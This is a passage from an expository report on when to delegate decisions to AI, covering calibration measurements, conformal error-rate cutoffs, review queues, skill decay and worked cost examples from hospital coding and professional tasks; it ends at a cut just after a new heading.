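Measurements from 2026 vary widely between tasks. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, asked models to predict their success before they started on computer tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. Choi and colleagues used exam questions that include images. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, included a quiz on reading charts, and *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) tested whether models could tell such portraits from real ones. The table gives average confidence minus accuracy, so a positive number means overconfidence:

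| Task | Model | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Open conjectures | ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | +51 |
| Command-line tasks | Qwen3.5-9B | +38 |
| Command-line tasks | GLM-5.2 | +13 |
| Reading charts | Gemini 3.1 Pro | +14 |
| Reading charts | GPT-5.6 Sol | +1 |
| Exam questions with images | Claude Sonnet 5 | +10 |
| Detecting AI portraits | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 |
| Detecting AI portraits | Claude Fable 5 | −6 |

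Versions of GPT-5.6 Sol are both at the top of the table and near the bottom, so a hospital can't assume that a model that is well calibrated on one task will be well calibrated on another. Models that report the same confidence can also differ in accuracy. On the chart quiz, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both reported about 98% confidence on average, but GPT-5.6 Sol was right 97% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 84%. On one of the command-line tasks, GLM-5.2 and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

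Calibration may be improving. In the portrait study, most of the models tested in June 2026 were overconfident, by up to 29 points, while the leading models tested in July were nearly calibrated or slightly underconfident. But *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found worse results for some somewhat older models. It tested 15 of them on four-choice questions and scored each by the average squared difference between its stated probability and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Five scored worse than they would have by guessing at random and always reporting 25%.

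*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports a more basic failure on a task of judging an author's age. For five of six frontier models, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the answer was right or tended to be higher when the answer was wrong. Delegating only when such a model's stated confidence exceeds a threshold would not help, so the delegator needs another way to estimate whether the model is right, such as its past accuracy.

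### Where the human and the AI disagree

Even calibrated confidence can mislead if the AI's accuracy at a given confidence level varies with what the human knows. Suppose the AI reports 0.80 on a batch of records and is right on 80% of them. Half come from a ward whose notes the coder knows well. The coder is right on 99% of these and the AI on 65%. On the other half, the coder is right on 91% and the AI on 95%. Delegating every record to the AI costs an average of $12 per record. If the hospital gives the coder the familiar ward and the AI the rest, the average falls to $7.80.

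*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) studies a person who combines her own confidence with the AI's. It proves that there are infinitely many situations in which the AI's confidence is perfectly calibrated, but every rule with the seemingly sensible property of making her more willing to act as either confidence rises is worse than the best possible rule.

The remedy is to calibrate the AI separately on cases where people are sure and cases where they are unsure. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) tested this in an online card game with 703 participants. The adjustment aligned the AI's confidence more closely with the participants' own and made its assistance more useful. A card game is a simple setting, and to use this method a hospital would first have to record how sure its coders are.

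The AI's reported confidence is least informative when the coder has already chosen a different code. Suppose the AI reports 80% confidence on each of 100 records and is right on 80 of them, while the coder is right on 95. If both are right on 76 records and both are wrong on 1, then the AI alone is right on 4 and the coder alone is right on 19. A coder who deferred to the AI on those 23 records because 80% seemed high would correct 4 errors and introduce 19.

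### Ignorance and ambiguity

A low probability can have two causes. The AI may have seen too few cases like this one, which researchers call *epistemic* uncertainty. Or the evidence may leave more than one answer open, which they call *aleatoric* uncertainty. A human who knows such cases can reduce epistemic uncertainty. Reducing aleatoric uncertainty requires more evidence, which a human may be able to get, for instance by phoning the doctor who wrote the notes.

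This affects who should decide, even if *p* is the same. Suppose the AI is 60% likely to be right on each of two records, so delegating either costs $24. The first describes a rare disease that the AI has hardly seen but the coder knows, so the coder's usual 5% error rate applies. Using the coder costs $15, so the coder should decide. The notes on the second record support two different codes, and the coder would be wrong 35% of the time. Using the coder then costs 12 + 0.35 × 60 = $33, so the hospital should delegate the record despite the AI's low confidence.

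*The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) applies the distinction to AI systems that prescribe drugs without a clinician approving each prescription. Utah is piloting such a system for renewals of 192 drugs. The paper argues that a prescribing system should pass low-confidence cases to a clinician and show whether the low confidence comes from ignorance or ambiguity. If the case is ambiguous, the system should show the clinician the competing options. If the cause is ignorance, it should show no recommendation, because clinicians tend to accept an AI's suggestion even when it is wrong.

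In a survey of 136 US clinicians who prescribe drugs, 67.4% said they would not permit AI prescribing without a calibrated mechanism for passing on low-confidence cases. The clinicians also rated the safety of a calibrated and an uncalibrated mechanism compared with an AI that never passes on a case, from 1 (much worse) to 5 (much better). The calibrated mechanism averaged 3.71 and the uncalibrated one 2.06, so on average they considered an uncalibrated mechanism less safe than none.

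In an ambiguous case, 71.0% of respondents wanted to see the competing options and 15.3% wanted no recommendation. When the model was ignorant, those shares were 36.9% and 46.9%. These are stated preferences, mostly from one university-associated hospital system, and the survey did not test whether either display prevents prescribing errors.

The expected-value model only partly supports the proposal. Under the model, a clinician should take the cases the AI doesn't understand. Passing an ambiguous case to a clinician is worthwhile only if the clinician can add something, such as knowledge of which side effects the patient would rather risk. The paper's argument for involving a clinician in ambiguous cases also depends on who should be responsible for the outcome, and the model's payoffs would have to include that responsibility.

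### Cutoffs with a guaranteed error rate

Instead of estimating *p* for each record, the hospital can look for a cutoff on the AI's score that keeps the error rate on delegated records below a chosen limit. Conformal methods find such a cutoff with a statistical guarantee that doesn't require the score to be calibrated. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, describes one version. The hospital collects records whose correct codes it knows and starts with a strict cutoff. It measures the AI's error rate on the records that score at or above the cutoff and adds a safety margin:

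margin = √(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

Here *n* is the number of records at or above the cutoff, and *δ* is the accepted risk that the chosen cutoff will break the limit. If the observed error rate plus the margin is within the limit, the hospital tries a lower cutoff. It stops at the first failure and uses the lowest cutoff that passed. With *δ* at 10% and 500 records, the margin is 5.5 points, so a limit of 10% requires an observed error rate of 4.5% or less.

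The guarantee therefore requires a lot of data or a very good model. Shen used a related method with 200 labelled questions per task and a tighter margin. Only three of 22 combinations of small model and task had a cutoff that could guarantee an error rate of at most 20%, and none had a cutoff that could guarantee at most 10%.

Kotte shows that if the AI's overall error rate *μ* is above the limit *α*, the hospital must withhold at least (*μ* − *α*)/(1 − *α*) of the records from the AI, however good the score is. For the batch with an error rate of 15.5%, a limit of 10% means withholding at least 6% of records. That minimum is enough only if the AI would have got every withheld record wrong. If the score can only separate the 70 stronger records from the 30 weaker ones, the hospital would have to withhold all 30.

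The method assumes that labelled and future records are independent draws from the same population. A new clinic or a change in how doctors write notes can break this assumption. In Kotte's tests, cutoffs set on one dataset and applied to another failed to keep errors within the limit in 14 of 16 cases where the model's overall error rate was above it. *CORA* (2026) uses a conformal cutoff to limit harmful actions by an agent that operates a phone. Independence is harder to justify there because each action changes the screen the agent acts on next.

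A guaranteed error rate is also an average over all delegated records, but the delegation threshold applies to each record. If the hospital set a limit of 16%, it could delegate all 100 records and stay within the limit, even though the coder should handle 30 of them.

### Acting on disagreement

Another approach does without a probability of being right and measures how differently the human and the AI behave. Sepúlveda-Fontaine and Amigó (2026), in *An Entropy-based Framework for Hybrid Coalitions in Game Theory. Part I*, record how often each has chosen each action in a given situation. They compare the two sets of frequencies, *P* and *Q*, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

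D = S((P + Q)/2) − ½S(P) − ½S(Q)

*S* is the entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, which is higher the more evenly the choices are spread. *D* is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if the human and the AI never choose the same action.

The AI acts if *D* is at or below a lower threshold, and the human acts if *D* is at or above an upper one. Between the two, a situation-specific rule determines who acts. In the version the paper develops, the human has the final say, and *D* can serve as the probability that the human steps in.

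Suppose the thresholds are 0.05 and 0.40, and the coder assigns code A to a certain kind of record 90% of the time and code B 10%. If the AI chooses A 80% of the time, *D* is 0.01 and the AI acts. If it chooses A half the time, *D* is 0.15, which is in the middle region. If it chooses A only 10% of the time, *D* is 0.53 and the coder decides.

The rule needs no answer key, which is useful when nobody learns the right answer until much later. But it contains no error cost or human cost, so it can't be used to decide whether a disagreement is worth the coder's time. Matching frequencies can also hide disagreement. If the coder and the AI each choose B for 10% of records, *D* is zero, even if they choose it for entirely different records and so disagree on 20% of them. And because the AI in this model learns by moving towards whichever action was carried out, it gradually copies the coder, including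 the coder's mistakes. *D* then falls, and the rule gives the AI more decisions without any evidence that it has become more accurate.

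## What human time costs

The hospital's delegation threshold of 0.75 depends on a human cost, *c*, of $12 per record. If the cost were really $6, the threshold would be 0.85, and if it were $24, it would be 0.55. An error in *c* can therefore be as harmful as an error in the AI's reported confidence, but most delegation models take *c* as given.

### What goes into the human cost

Paid time is the easiest part to measure. If the coder spends 12 minutes on a record and costs the hospital $45 an hour, the record costs $9. But a salaried coder earns the same whether or not she codes this record, so the hospital saves the $9 only if it can shorten her hours or give her other useful work.

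Researchers often measure mental effort with questionnaires such as NASA's Task Load Index, in which people rate a task on six scales, including mental demand and frustration. These ratings don't give effort a monetary value, so to include effort in *c*, a modeller also needs a measure such as how much pay people would give up for an easier task.

Experimenters can measure the cost of an interruption by timing how long people take to resume what they were doing. This cost depends on when the interruption comes, so Horvitz penalized needless actions more heavily when the user was concentrating.

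The loss from delay is the waiting time multiplied by the loss per hour of waiting. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) separates this loss from the rest of the human cost. Its model has a fixed fee for each expert review and a holding cost for each question in the queue, charged every round until an expert answers it.

Adding these parts into one number hides how each changes separately. Suppose the hospital's $12 consists of $9 in pay, $2 for the interruption and $1 for the delay to the bill. If the AI passed on difficult records in batches of ten, the interruption would cost only 20 cents per record, but the delay might cost $3. The total would be $12.20, so the threshold would hardly move. At the end of the month, when bills are urgent, delay might cost three times as much. The human cost would then be $14 without batches, giving a threshold of 0.72,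 and $18.20 with them, giving a threshold of 0.65.

The sum also doesn't show who bears each part of it. The hospital pays the wages, the coder puts in the effort, and whoever needs the bill has to wait. That difference was one source of the conflict between worker and institution in Huang and colleagues' model.

### The implied price of a limited reviewer

A hospital with one coder can't buy another 12 minutes of coding whenever a record needs them. Time she spends on one record is taken from another, so its real cost is the value of the work she would have done on the other record.

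The gain from giving a record to the coder, before counting her time, is the AI's expected loss minus hers, or L × (1 − p − e). Here are six records, ranked by that gain:

| Record | AI right | Coder wrong | Error cost | Gain from using the coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 5% | $600 | $30 |
| B | 60% | 5% | $60 | $21 |
| C | 70% | 5% | $60 | $15 |
| D | 80% | 5% | $60 | $9 |
| E | 50% | 45% | $60 | $3 |
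| F | 95% | 5% | $60 | $0 |

If the coder has time for two records, she should take A and B, for a total gain of $51. Time for a third would let her take C and gain another $15. That $15, the value of the best case left unreviewed, is the *implied price* of her time. With *c* set at $15, the threshold formula sends A and B to the coder and D, E and F to the AI. For C, the threshold is exactly 0.70, so both choices are equally good.

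The hospital can also use the implied price to decide when to hire. If extra coding costs $12 per record, the hospital should pay for one more record, because C is worth $15. The implied price is then $9, so the hospital should stop there. *Optimal Policy Learning under Budget and Coverage Constraints* (2026) gives the general version, in which the price is the marginal value of relaxing the budget and a case qualifies if its benefit exceeds its cost at that price.

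When cases take different amounts of time, the ranking should use gain per minute. If A took 40 minutes and the others 10 each, a coder with 40 minutes would gain $30 from A alone, or $48 from B, C, D and E together.

### Ranking cases by what the human adds

If the coder instead gets the records on which the AI is least sure, E and B in the table, the total gain is only $24. The AI is guessing on E, but the coder is nearly guessing too. Record A ranks fifth by the AI's uncertainty, although errors on it cost ten times as much as errors on the other records.

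*Differentiable Learning Under Triage* (2021) proves that, for any fixed share of cases going to humans, the best rule gives a case to a human when the model's error exceeds the human's by more than a set threshold. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (2019) tried this on images by training one program to predict the human's errors and another to predict the machine's. Ranking cases by the difference between the two predictions worked better than ranking them by the algorithm's uncertainty. Ranking by uncertainty still beat using only humans or only the algorithm, so it is a reasonable fallback for an organisation that has no records of human errors.

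A weak reviewer can make a system less accurate. In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), a case study of an environmental AI system, the AI was right on 93% of the cases that the deferral rule passed to a simulated reviewer. A reviewer with 95% accuracy raised the system's accuracy from 92.7% to 93.6%, and one with 90% accuracy lowered it to 91.3%. When missed cases had a low cost, review cost slightly more than the errors it prevented, even with good reviewers. When a miss cost 20 times as much, the system with review had a total cost 78% lower than full automation.

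The gain from review also depends on whether anyone can still act on the error. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) ranks AI answers by how likely they are to be wrong, whether a reviewer could help, how much harm an error would do and how much effort the review would take. When only 20% of answers could be reviewed, this ranking did about as well as ranking by risk alone on one measure of exposure to wrong answers. It did better on a second measure, but that result depends on the benchmark's assumptions about which types of error a reviewer can act on.

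A review is worth nothing if it cannot change the decision. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, prove that the value of consulting a person is the expected loss from keeping the AI's choice after hearing the person's opinion. Suppose an AI estimates a 40% chance that a patient has a certain condition. A radiologist's reading would lower this to 25% two times in three and raise it to 70% one time in three. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the hospital treats the patient when the probability is above 50%. The reading changes the decision one time in three, and in those cases the new decision is right 70% of the time instead of 30%, so the reading adds about 13 percentage points of accuracy. If a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, the hospital treats when the probability is above one in six, so the reading adds nothing because the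 hospital would treat this patient either way.

Shah and colleagues tested their ranking with an AI model and five radiologists' readings of 500 chest X-rays. When both kinds of error were equally bad and only 10% of the images could be reviewed, their ranking raised accuracy by 8.8 points, compared with 7.4 for ranking by the AI's uncertainty and about 4.5 for ranking by how informative the radiologist's reading was likely to be. When a false alarm was five times as bad as a miss, readings rarely changed the decision and every ranking gained almost nothing. A hospital that pays for review because its radiologists know things the AI doesn't could therefore gain very little.

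### Spreading reviews across kinds of work

An organisation may have to plan its reviews by type of task, before it sees individual cases. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, gives a formula for the smallest share of outputs that reviewers must cover to reach a target accuracy:

(target accuracy − AI accuracy) / (AI error rate × share of errors that reviewers catch)

If the AI is right 55% of the time, reviewers catch 65% of the errors in the outputs they check, and the target accuracy is 80%, reviewers must check 85% of the outputs. In the hospital's earlier batch of 100 records, the AI was right 84.5% of the time. If the coder catches 90% of the errors in the records she reviews and the target accuracy is 95%, she must review 75 of the 100 records.

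That assumes she picks records at random. Reviewing one of the 30 weaker records, on which the AI was 60% likely to be right, removes 0.36 errors on average, and reviewing one of the 70 stronger ones removes 0.045. If she reviews only the 30 weaker records, accuracy reaches 95.3%. Azevedo therefore recommends using limited review time where it most improves the final output or most extends the time the system can run before someone has to intervene. In a chain of AI agents, this is often an early step, because an error there spoils the work of every later step.

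Azevedo's formula for how much of each type of task the AI should handle under oversight is harder to accept. The share is proportional to σ√(σ(1 − σ)), where σ is the AI's accuracy, so it peaks at 75% accuracy. If the AI handled 60% of tasks at that accuracy, it would handle 46% of tasks at 50% accuracy and only 18% at 99%. Under the delegation threshold, it would normally handle all of that last group. The difference comes from Azevedo's cost function, which assigns oversight the highest cost where the AI is nearly always right or nearly always wrong. Azevedo's explanation is that reviews of a strong AI rarely find errors, but that is a reason to review less rather than to delegate less. The evidence comes from simulations and one reconstructed software workflow, with no comparison against strong alternatives.

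### Queues and late feedback

When cases arrive unpredictably, each one sent to a human delays the cases behind it, so the value of human time changes from hour to hour. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, study this on social media platforms. They cite Facebook's figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts per reviewer each month.

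In their model, an AI keeps or removes each new post immediately and may also send it to human reviewers, who can reverse the decision. Let *r* be the expected loss per period from the AI's decision, *ℓ* the number of periods for which people view the post, and *Q* the number of posts of the same type waiting for review. The platform sends the post to review if

β × r × ℓ ≥ Q

The left side is the expected loss from leaving the post to the AI, multiplied by a weight β. The queue length *Q* measures how scarce review time is. Lykouris and Weng set β to 1/√(Kℓ), where *K* is the number of types and *ℓ* here is the longest viewing time of any type. With one type of post, a viewing time of 400 periods and an expected loss of 0.5 per period, β is 0.05 and the left side is 10. The platform then sends a new post to review only if no more than ten posts are already waiting.

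The loss *r* depends on both the average harmfulness of posts of one type and how much their harmfulness varies. A type that is clearly harmless on average can deserve more review than a borderline type if some of its posts are very harmful and the AI can't tell which.

Lykouris and Weng use a simple case to show why a platform needs a rule like this. One post arrives each period, and a single reviewer finishes a review in half of the periods. If the AI decides everything, every post carries its full expected loss, although the reviewer could have handled half of them. If every post goes to review, the queue grows by about one post every two periods. Eventually, people have stopped viewing most posts by the time the reviewer reaches them. In a simulation where the number of reviewers kept switching between nine and two, the queue-based rule stayed close to the best achievable result. Rules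 that ignored the queue generally had losses that grew in proportion to how long people viewed the posts.

Saketos and colleagues include the queue in the delegation threshold. They assume that experts are always right, so the threshold has the familiar form 1 − *c*/*L*, where *c* is now the review fee plus the cost of the extra waiting that one more question causes. In their main experiments, an error costs 1, a review costs 0.25, each waiting question costs 0.03 per round, and the experts finish a question in 35% of rounds. Their formulas give a threshold in the final round of 0.69 if nobody is waiting, 0.44 if three questions are waiting and 0.09 if seven are. In that round, an answer that is 50% likely to be right would go to an expert if the queue is empty, but straight to the user if three questions are waiting.

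Reviews also show how accurate the AI is. A queue delays this information, and cases that nobody reviews provide none. Lykouris and Weng give an example in which half of text posts and 95% of videos are harmful, but the platform doesn't yet know this about videos. The queue of text posts is always longer, so the reviewers keep working on text and never reach a video. With no evidence against videos, the AI leaves them all up. The remedy is to reserve one priority place in the queue for a post whose review would improve later decisions.

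Saketos and colleagues start from a pessimistic estimate of the AI's accuracy, so more cases go to experts until evidence accumulates. A system that uses the plain average instead can stop requesting reviews after a few lucky answers and never get the evidence needed to correct its estimate.

### Skills that fade when people delegate

The threshold formula treats the coder's error rate *e* as fixed. If she loses skill at the tasks she delegates, *e* rises as she delegates more, and the threshold falls.

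Suppose the hospital delegates a type of record on which the AI is right 80% of the time. After a year with less practice, the coder gets 15% of her remaining records wrong, as she did when tired, so the threshold is again 0.65. The AI is right on 70% of a second type of record. The hospital used to give these to the coder because each cost $15 with her and $18 with the AI. Each would now cost $21 with her, so the hospital delegates them too. Both decisions were correct when the hospital made them, but each record of the second type now costs $3 more than before.

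Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning Under AI Delegation*, model this feedback over time. Let *θ* be the person's skill and *A* the AI's, both between 0 and 1, and let *d* be the share of tasks that the person delegates. The expected loss on a task is (1 − θ)² if the person does it and (1 − A)² if the AI does. Skill and delegation change at these rates:

Skill: θ(1 − θ) × [(1 − d)(1 − θ) − Δdθ]

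Delegation: κd(1 − d) × [(1 − θ)² − (1 − A)²]

A person's skill grows with practice and decays with delegation at a speed set by Δ. The person delegates more while the AI is better than they are and less while it is worse, and κ sets how fast delegation changes.

The system has two stable outcomes. In one the person is fully skilled and delegates nothing, and in the other the person has no skill and delegates everything. Between them lies a balance point where the person is exactly as skilled as the AI and delegates a share (1 − A)/(1 − (1 − Δ)A), which is one third if *A* is 0.5 and Δ is 2. This balance is unstable, because almost any small change starts a drift towards one of the two stable outcomes. (Skill and delegation can also stand still at two other points, with both at 0 or both at 1, but these are unstable too.)

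Beginners are most at risk of losing their skill. With *A* at 0.5, a person with a skill of 0.2 ends up with none if they start by delegating more than about 7% of tasks. A better AI lowers this limit at every level of skill. It can also prolong the period in which people who delegate do better than they would have alone, which makes the eventual loss harder to foresee. Overestimating the AI also makes people more likely to end up with low skill.

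These results rest on strong assumptions. They treat skill as a single number and assume that people know exactly how well they and the AI perform, and that nobody checks the AI's work, though checking might preserve some skill. They also assume that without AI everyone eventually becomes perfect at the task, which is why delegating is always worse in the long run. If people level off below the AI's skill, delegating may remain the better choice for the task itself, and the lost skill matters mainly when the AI fails or someone has to check it. Huang and Vishnoi cite experiments in which AI help improved students' work in mathematics but lowered their scores once they lost access. These experiments support the claim about learners but are weaker evidence that experts lose skills they already have.

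The model also leaves out the cost of human time, *c*. Including it makes the low-skill outcome more likely, because delegation then grows whenever (1 − θ)² + *c* exceeds (1 − *A*)². If *A* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.09, people start to delegate less only when their skill, θ, is above 0.6, compared with 0.5 when the cost is left out. With the same *A* and *c* above 0.25, even a perfectly skilled person gradually hands over everything.

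A static model can include skill loss by giving practice a value. If coding a record by hand preserves skill worth $6 to the hospital later, the net human cost is $6 instead of $12 and the threshold rises to 0.85. The coder would then keep the records on which the AI is right 80% of the time, at an extra cost of $3 each today. The $6 is hard to estimate because it depends on how quickly skill fades and how likely the hospital is to need the skill again.

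### Control and blame

One objection to all these calculations is that people may want to decide for themselves, even when an AI would do as well for less. They may also bear blame differently when an AI errs. The expected-value model can include both. Let *v* be the value of making the decision oneself, and let errors cost L_H when the human makes them and L_AI when the AI does, with blame included. The threshold becomes

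p\* = 1 − (e × L_H + c − v)/L_AI

If the coder's control over a record is worth $3, the hospital's threshold rises from 0.75 to 0.80. Extra blame of $15 for each AI error raises it by the same amount. The two motives can lead to different decisions when the AI is very accurate. A person who only fears blame would delegate to a perfect AI because it makes no errors, but a person who values control at more than $15 per record would not, because delegation saves at most $15 per record.

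Blame can also make people more willing to delegate. Suppose a coder bears the equivalent of $60 when she makes an error but only $30 when the AI does, because she can blame the software. If the other numbers stay the same, her threshold is 1 − 15/30 = 0.50. The hospital loses $60 either way, so its threshold is still 0.75. She would delegate records on which the AI is 60% likely to be right, against the hospital's interest.

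Whether *v* should count depends on whose decision it is. A patient choosing between two treatments can reasonably value making the choice herself. A coder's wish to keep control of a billing code is a weaker reason for the hospital to accept more errors, though it might still matter if she would otherwise quit.

A large enough *v* can justify any refusal to delegate, so a modeller should estimate *v* separately from the behaviour it is meant to explain. One way is to offer people AIs of known accuracy, including a perfect one, and record how much they would pay to make the decision themselves.

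## Delegating and then checking the result

The hospital can also let the AI code a record and have the coder check the codes before the bill goes out. Suppose for now that a check finds every error and that the coder redoes any record that fails. If a check takes time *R*, coding by hand takes time *H*, and the AI is right with probability *p*, the expected time per record is R + (1 − p)H. This is less than *H* when

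p > R/H

If the coder needs 4 minutes to check a record and 12 to code one, trying the AI first saves time when it codes more than a third of records correctly. The threshold was 75% without checking because every AI error cost the hospital $60, whereas with checking an error only takes up the coder's time.

### Trying the AI first on professional work

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, applied this rule to OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a slide deck. On 220 tasks, experts needed an average of 404 minutes to do the work and 109 minutes to review an AI's attempt, so the break-even success rate is 109/404, or about 27%. The full formula adds the AI's own working time, *M*:

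Expected time = M + R + (1 − p)H

GPT-5 succeeded 39% of the time and took about 4.5 minutes per task. The expected time is therefore 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes, which is 1.12 times as fast as an expert working alone. The table gives the speed-up for four models, where 1 means no change:

| Model | Success rate | AI alone, no review | Try once, then fix | Keep trying until it succeeds |
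|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

These are 2025 models, and newer ones should succeed more often. But even if every attempt were right, the expert would still spend 109 minutes reviewing each one, so the work could be at most 3.7 times as fast. Speeding it up further would require faster or fewer reviews.

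The last column assumes that each new attempt has the same chance of success as the first. The expected time is then (M + R)/p, or 291 minutes for GPT-5, and if one attempt is worth making, the expert should keep trying until one succeeds. Patwardhan and colleagues think this underrates the AI, because a user can improve the instructions after a failure and gets quicker at reviewing. But a failure may be a sign that the task is beyond the AI. If GPT-5 always succeeded on the same 39% of tasks, a second attempt at a failed task would waste almost two hours.

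The success rate is also strict, because an attempt counts as a success only if graders preferred it to a human expert's work. When other experts rated GPT-5's losing attempts, about 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and the rest described usable work. If the expert redid only the unusable attempts, at most 18% of tasks would need redoing, and the speed-up would be about 2.2. Roughly 3% of the failures were catastrophic, for example a wrong diagnosis. The formula treats these like any other failure, because it assumes that the reviewer always catches them.

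### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose a check costs the hospital $4 and finds a share *q* of the AI's errors, without ever rejecting correct codes. Redoing a record costs $15 on average, including the coder's own mistakes. The expected costs per record are:

Coder: 15

AI, unchecked: (1 − p) × 60

AI, checked: 4 + (1 − p) × [15q + 60(1 − q)]

The best choice depends on how often the AI is right and how good the check is:

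| Errors found by the check | Coder codes by hand | AI codes, coder checks | AI codes, no check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | AI right below 27% | 27% to 91% | above 91% |
| 50% | below 71% | 71% to 82% | above 82% |
| 30% | below 75% | never | above 75% |

A check that misses many errors is worth paying for only within a narrow range of AI accuracy, and a $4 check that finds less than about 36% of errors is never worth it. A hospital that assumes its coders catch every error would let an AI that is right half the time code records first, at an expected cost of $11.50 per record. If the coders catch only half of the errors, the expected cost is actually $22.75 per record, and coding by hand would have been cheaper.

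### Choosing how hard to check

The share of errors found depends on how much effort goes into looking for them. In the model by Huang and colleagues, the worker chooses this checking effort, *s*, along with the probability of delegating, *d*. Let *p_w* and *p_a* be the success probabilities of the worker and the AI, and *C_w* and *C_a* what it costs each of them to do the task. Effort *s* costs *C_v(s)* and finds a share *φ(s)* of the AI's errors. The probability of success is

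(1 − d)p_w + d[p_a + (1 − p_a)φ(s)p_w]

The last term is the chance that the AI errs, the worker notices, and the worker then gets it right. The expected cost is

(1 − d)C_w + d[C_a + C_v(s) + (1 − p_a)φ(s)C_w]

With *L* as the worker's error cost, the gain from delegating the task instead of doing it by hand is

f(s) = C_w − C_a − L(p_w − p_a) + (1 − p_a)(L × p_w − C_w)φ(s) − C_v(s)

The first three terms are the gain from delegating without a check, and the last two are what checking adds. A worker who delegates with probability *d* gains d × f(s), so utility is linear in *d*. The worker should therefore always delegate (*d* = 1) if f(s) is positive at the best level of effort, and never delegate (*d* = 0) if it is negative. A worker would delegate only part of the time if delegation carried a penalty that rose faster than *d*. Huang and colleagues add a penalty of 0.1 × d², which makes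 partial delegation best when the gain f(s) is between 0 and 0.2.

That leaves three kinds of behaviour: working by hand, delegating without checking, and delegating with a check. The worker's choice depends on how burdensome the task is by hand and how good the worker is at finding errors. Huang and colleagues measure skill at finding errors by *α*. In their illustration, a worker who puts effort *s* into checking finds a share φ(s) = 1 − 1/(1 + 2αs) of the AI's errors, so a worker with *α* = 1 who makes the maximum effort of 1 finds two thirds of them.

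The worker from the start of this report, who is right 75% of the time and spends 2.5 units on the task, gains 1.1 by delegating to an AI that is right 65% of the time. Checking is worth some effort only if *α* is above 0.18. The best amount of effort is close to zero just above that point and rises gradually as *α* increases.

Workers switch abruptly from working by hand to delegating. A worker who is bad at checking works by hand as long as this costs less than 1.4 units and delegates everything once it costs more. At that point the success rate drops from 75% to 65%. A worker for whom the task costs only 1 unit works by hand until *α* reaches 0.353, and then delegates every task with a checking effort of 0.75. An employer who watched this worker improve at checking would see no change for a long time, and then a sudden switch to delegating every task.

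### How rational delegation can harm the employer

With the institution's payoffs from the earlier example (a gain of 14, a loss of 12 and 30% of the worker's costs), the formulas give these results for four workers:

| Cost by hand | Checking skill α | Worker's best choice | Success rate | Value to employer without AI | Value with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.10 | Delegate, no check | 65% | 6.75 | 4.90 |
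| 2.5 | 1.00 | Delegate and check | 80% | 6.75 | 8.48 |
| 1.0 | 0.35 | Work by hand | 75% | 7.20 | 7.20 |
| 1.0 | 0.36 | Delegate and check | 74% | 7.20 | 7.05 |

None of the workers in the table is lazy or misinformed. The first row repeats the earlier example, in which unchecked delegation is better for the worker and worse for the employer. The last two workers are almost identical, but the slightly better checker is worth less to the employer. That worker checks just well enough to find delegation attractive, but not well enough to make up for the AI's errors. The employer benefits only once *α* passes about 0.39.

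A better AI can similarly reduce the worker's value to the employer. A worker who spends 1 unit on the task and has an *α* of 0.1 works by hand when the AI is right 65% of the time, and is worth 7.20 to the employer. If the employer buys an AI that is right 70% of the time, the worker delegates without checking and the value falls to 6.20. If the AI is still right only 65% of the time but the worker believes it is right 70% of the time, the value falls to 4.90.

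Huang and colleagues chose these numbers to make the effects visible, so they can't be used to estimate how common the harm is. The harm requires an employer who has much more at stake in a success than the worker does, relative to their shares of the cost. That is plausible for a hospital or a bank, but less so for a self-employed translator, who keeps the savings but also loses the client if the work is bad.

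### One clinician, 38 cases

Huang and colleagues also show how to get the model's inputs from records. They use a dataset of chest X-ray readings that clinicians made with and without an AI's output, and follow one clinician over 38 cases. A reading counts as right only if it matches the experts' labels for all 14 conditions.

| | Share right | Cases right | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 0.447 | 17 | 172.5 |
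| AI alone | 0.368 | 14 | about 0 |
| Clinician with AI | 0.395 | 15 | 116.8 |

The model treats the clinician with AI as someone who delegates and then checks. Solving the success formula for the share of errors found gives

φ = (15/38 − 14/38) / (24/38 × 17/38) = 0.093

The cost formula then gives a checking time of 106.7, or 62% of the time needed to read the X-ray alone. By the try-then-fix rule, even a perfect check would save time only if the AI were right in more than 62% of cases.

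With the AI, the clinician saves 55.7 units of time per case but is right 5.3 percentage points less often. This is worthwhile only if avoiding an error is worth less than about 1,060 units of time. Huang and colleagues assume that the clinician's checking effort was optimal, which implies that avoiding an error is worth 4,646 units. At that value, the clinician should read the X-rays alone, and the model classifies this clinician as one who works by hand.

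The estimates are fragile. The 9.3% detection rate depends on a single case, because the clinician with AI got only one more case right than the AI alone. Huang and colleagues reached the time of 116.8 by subtracting an estimate of the time spent on the interface and on entering answers. Before this adjustment, the recorded time was longer with the AI than without it. They also removed cases in which the clinician seemed to have overridden a correct AI answer, since the model doesn't allow for that mistake. They present the exercise as a way of mapping data to parameters, not as a validation of the model.

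### Paying people to check

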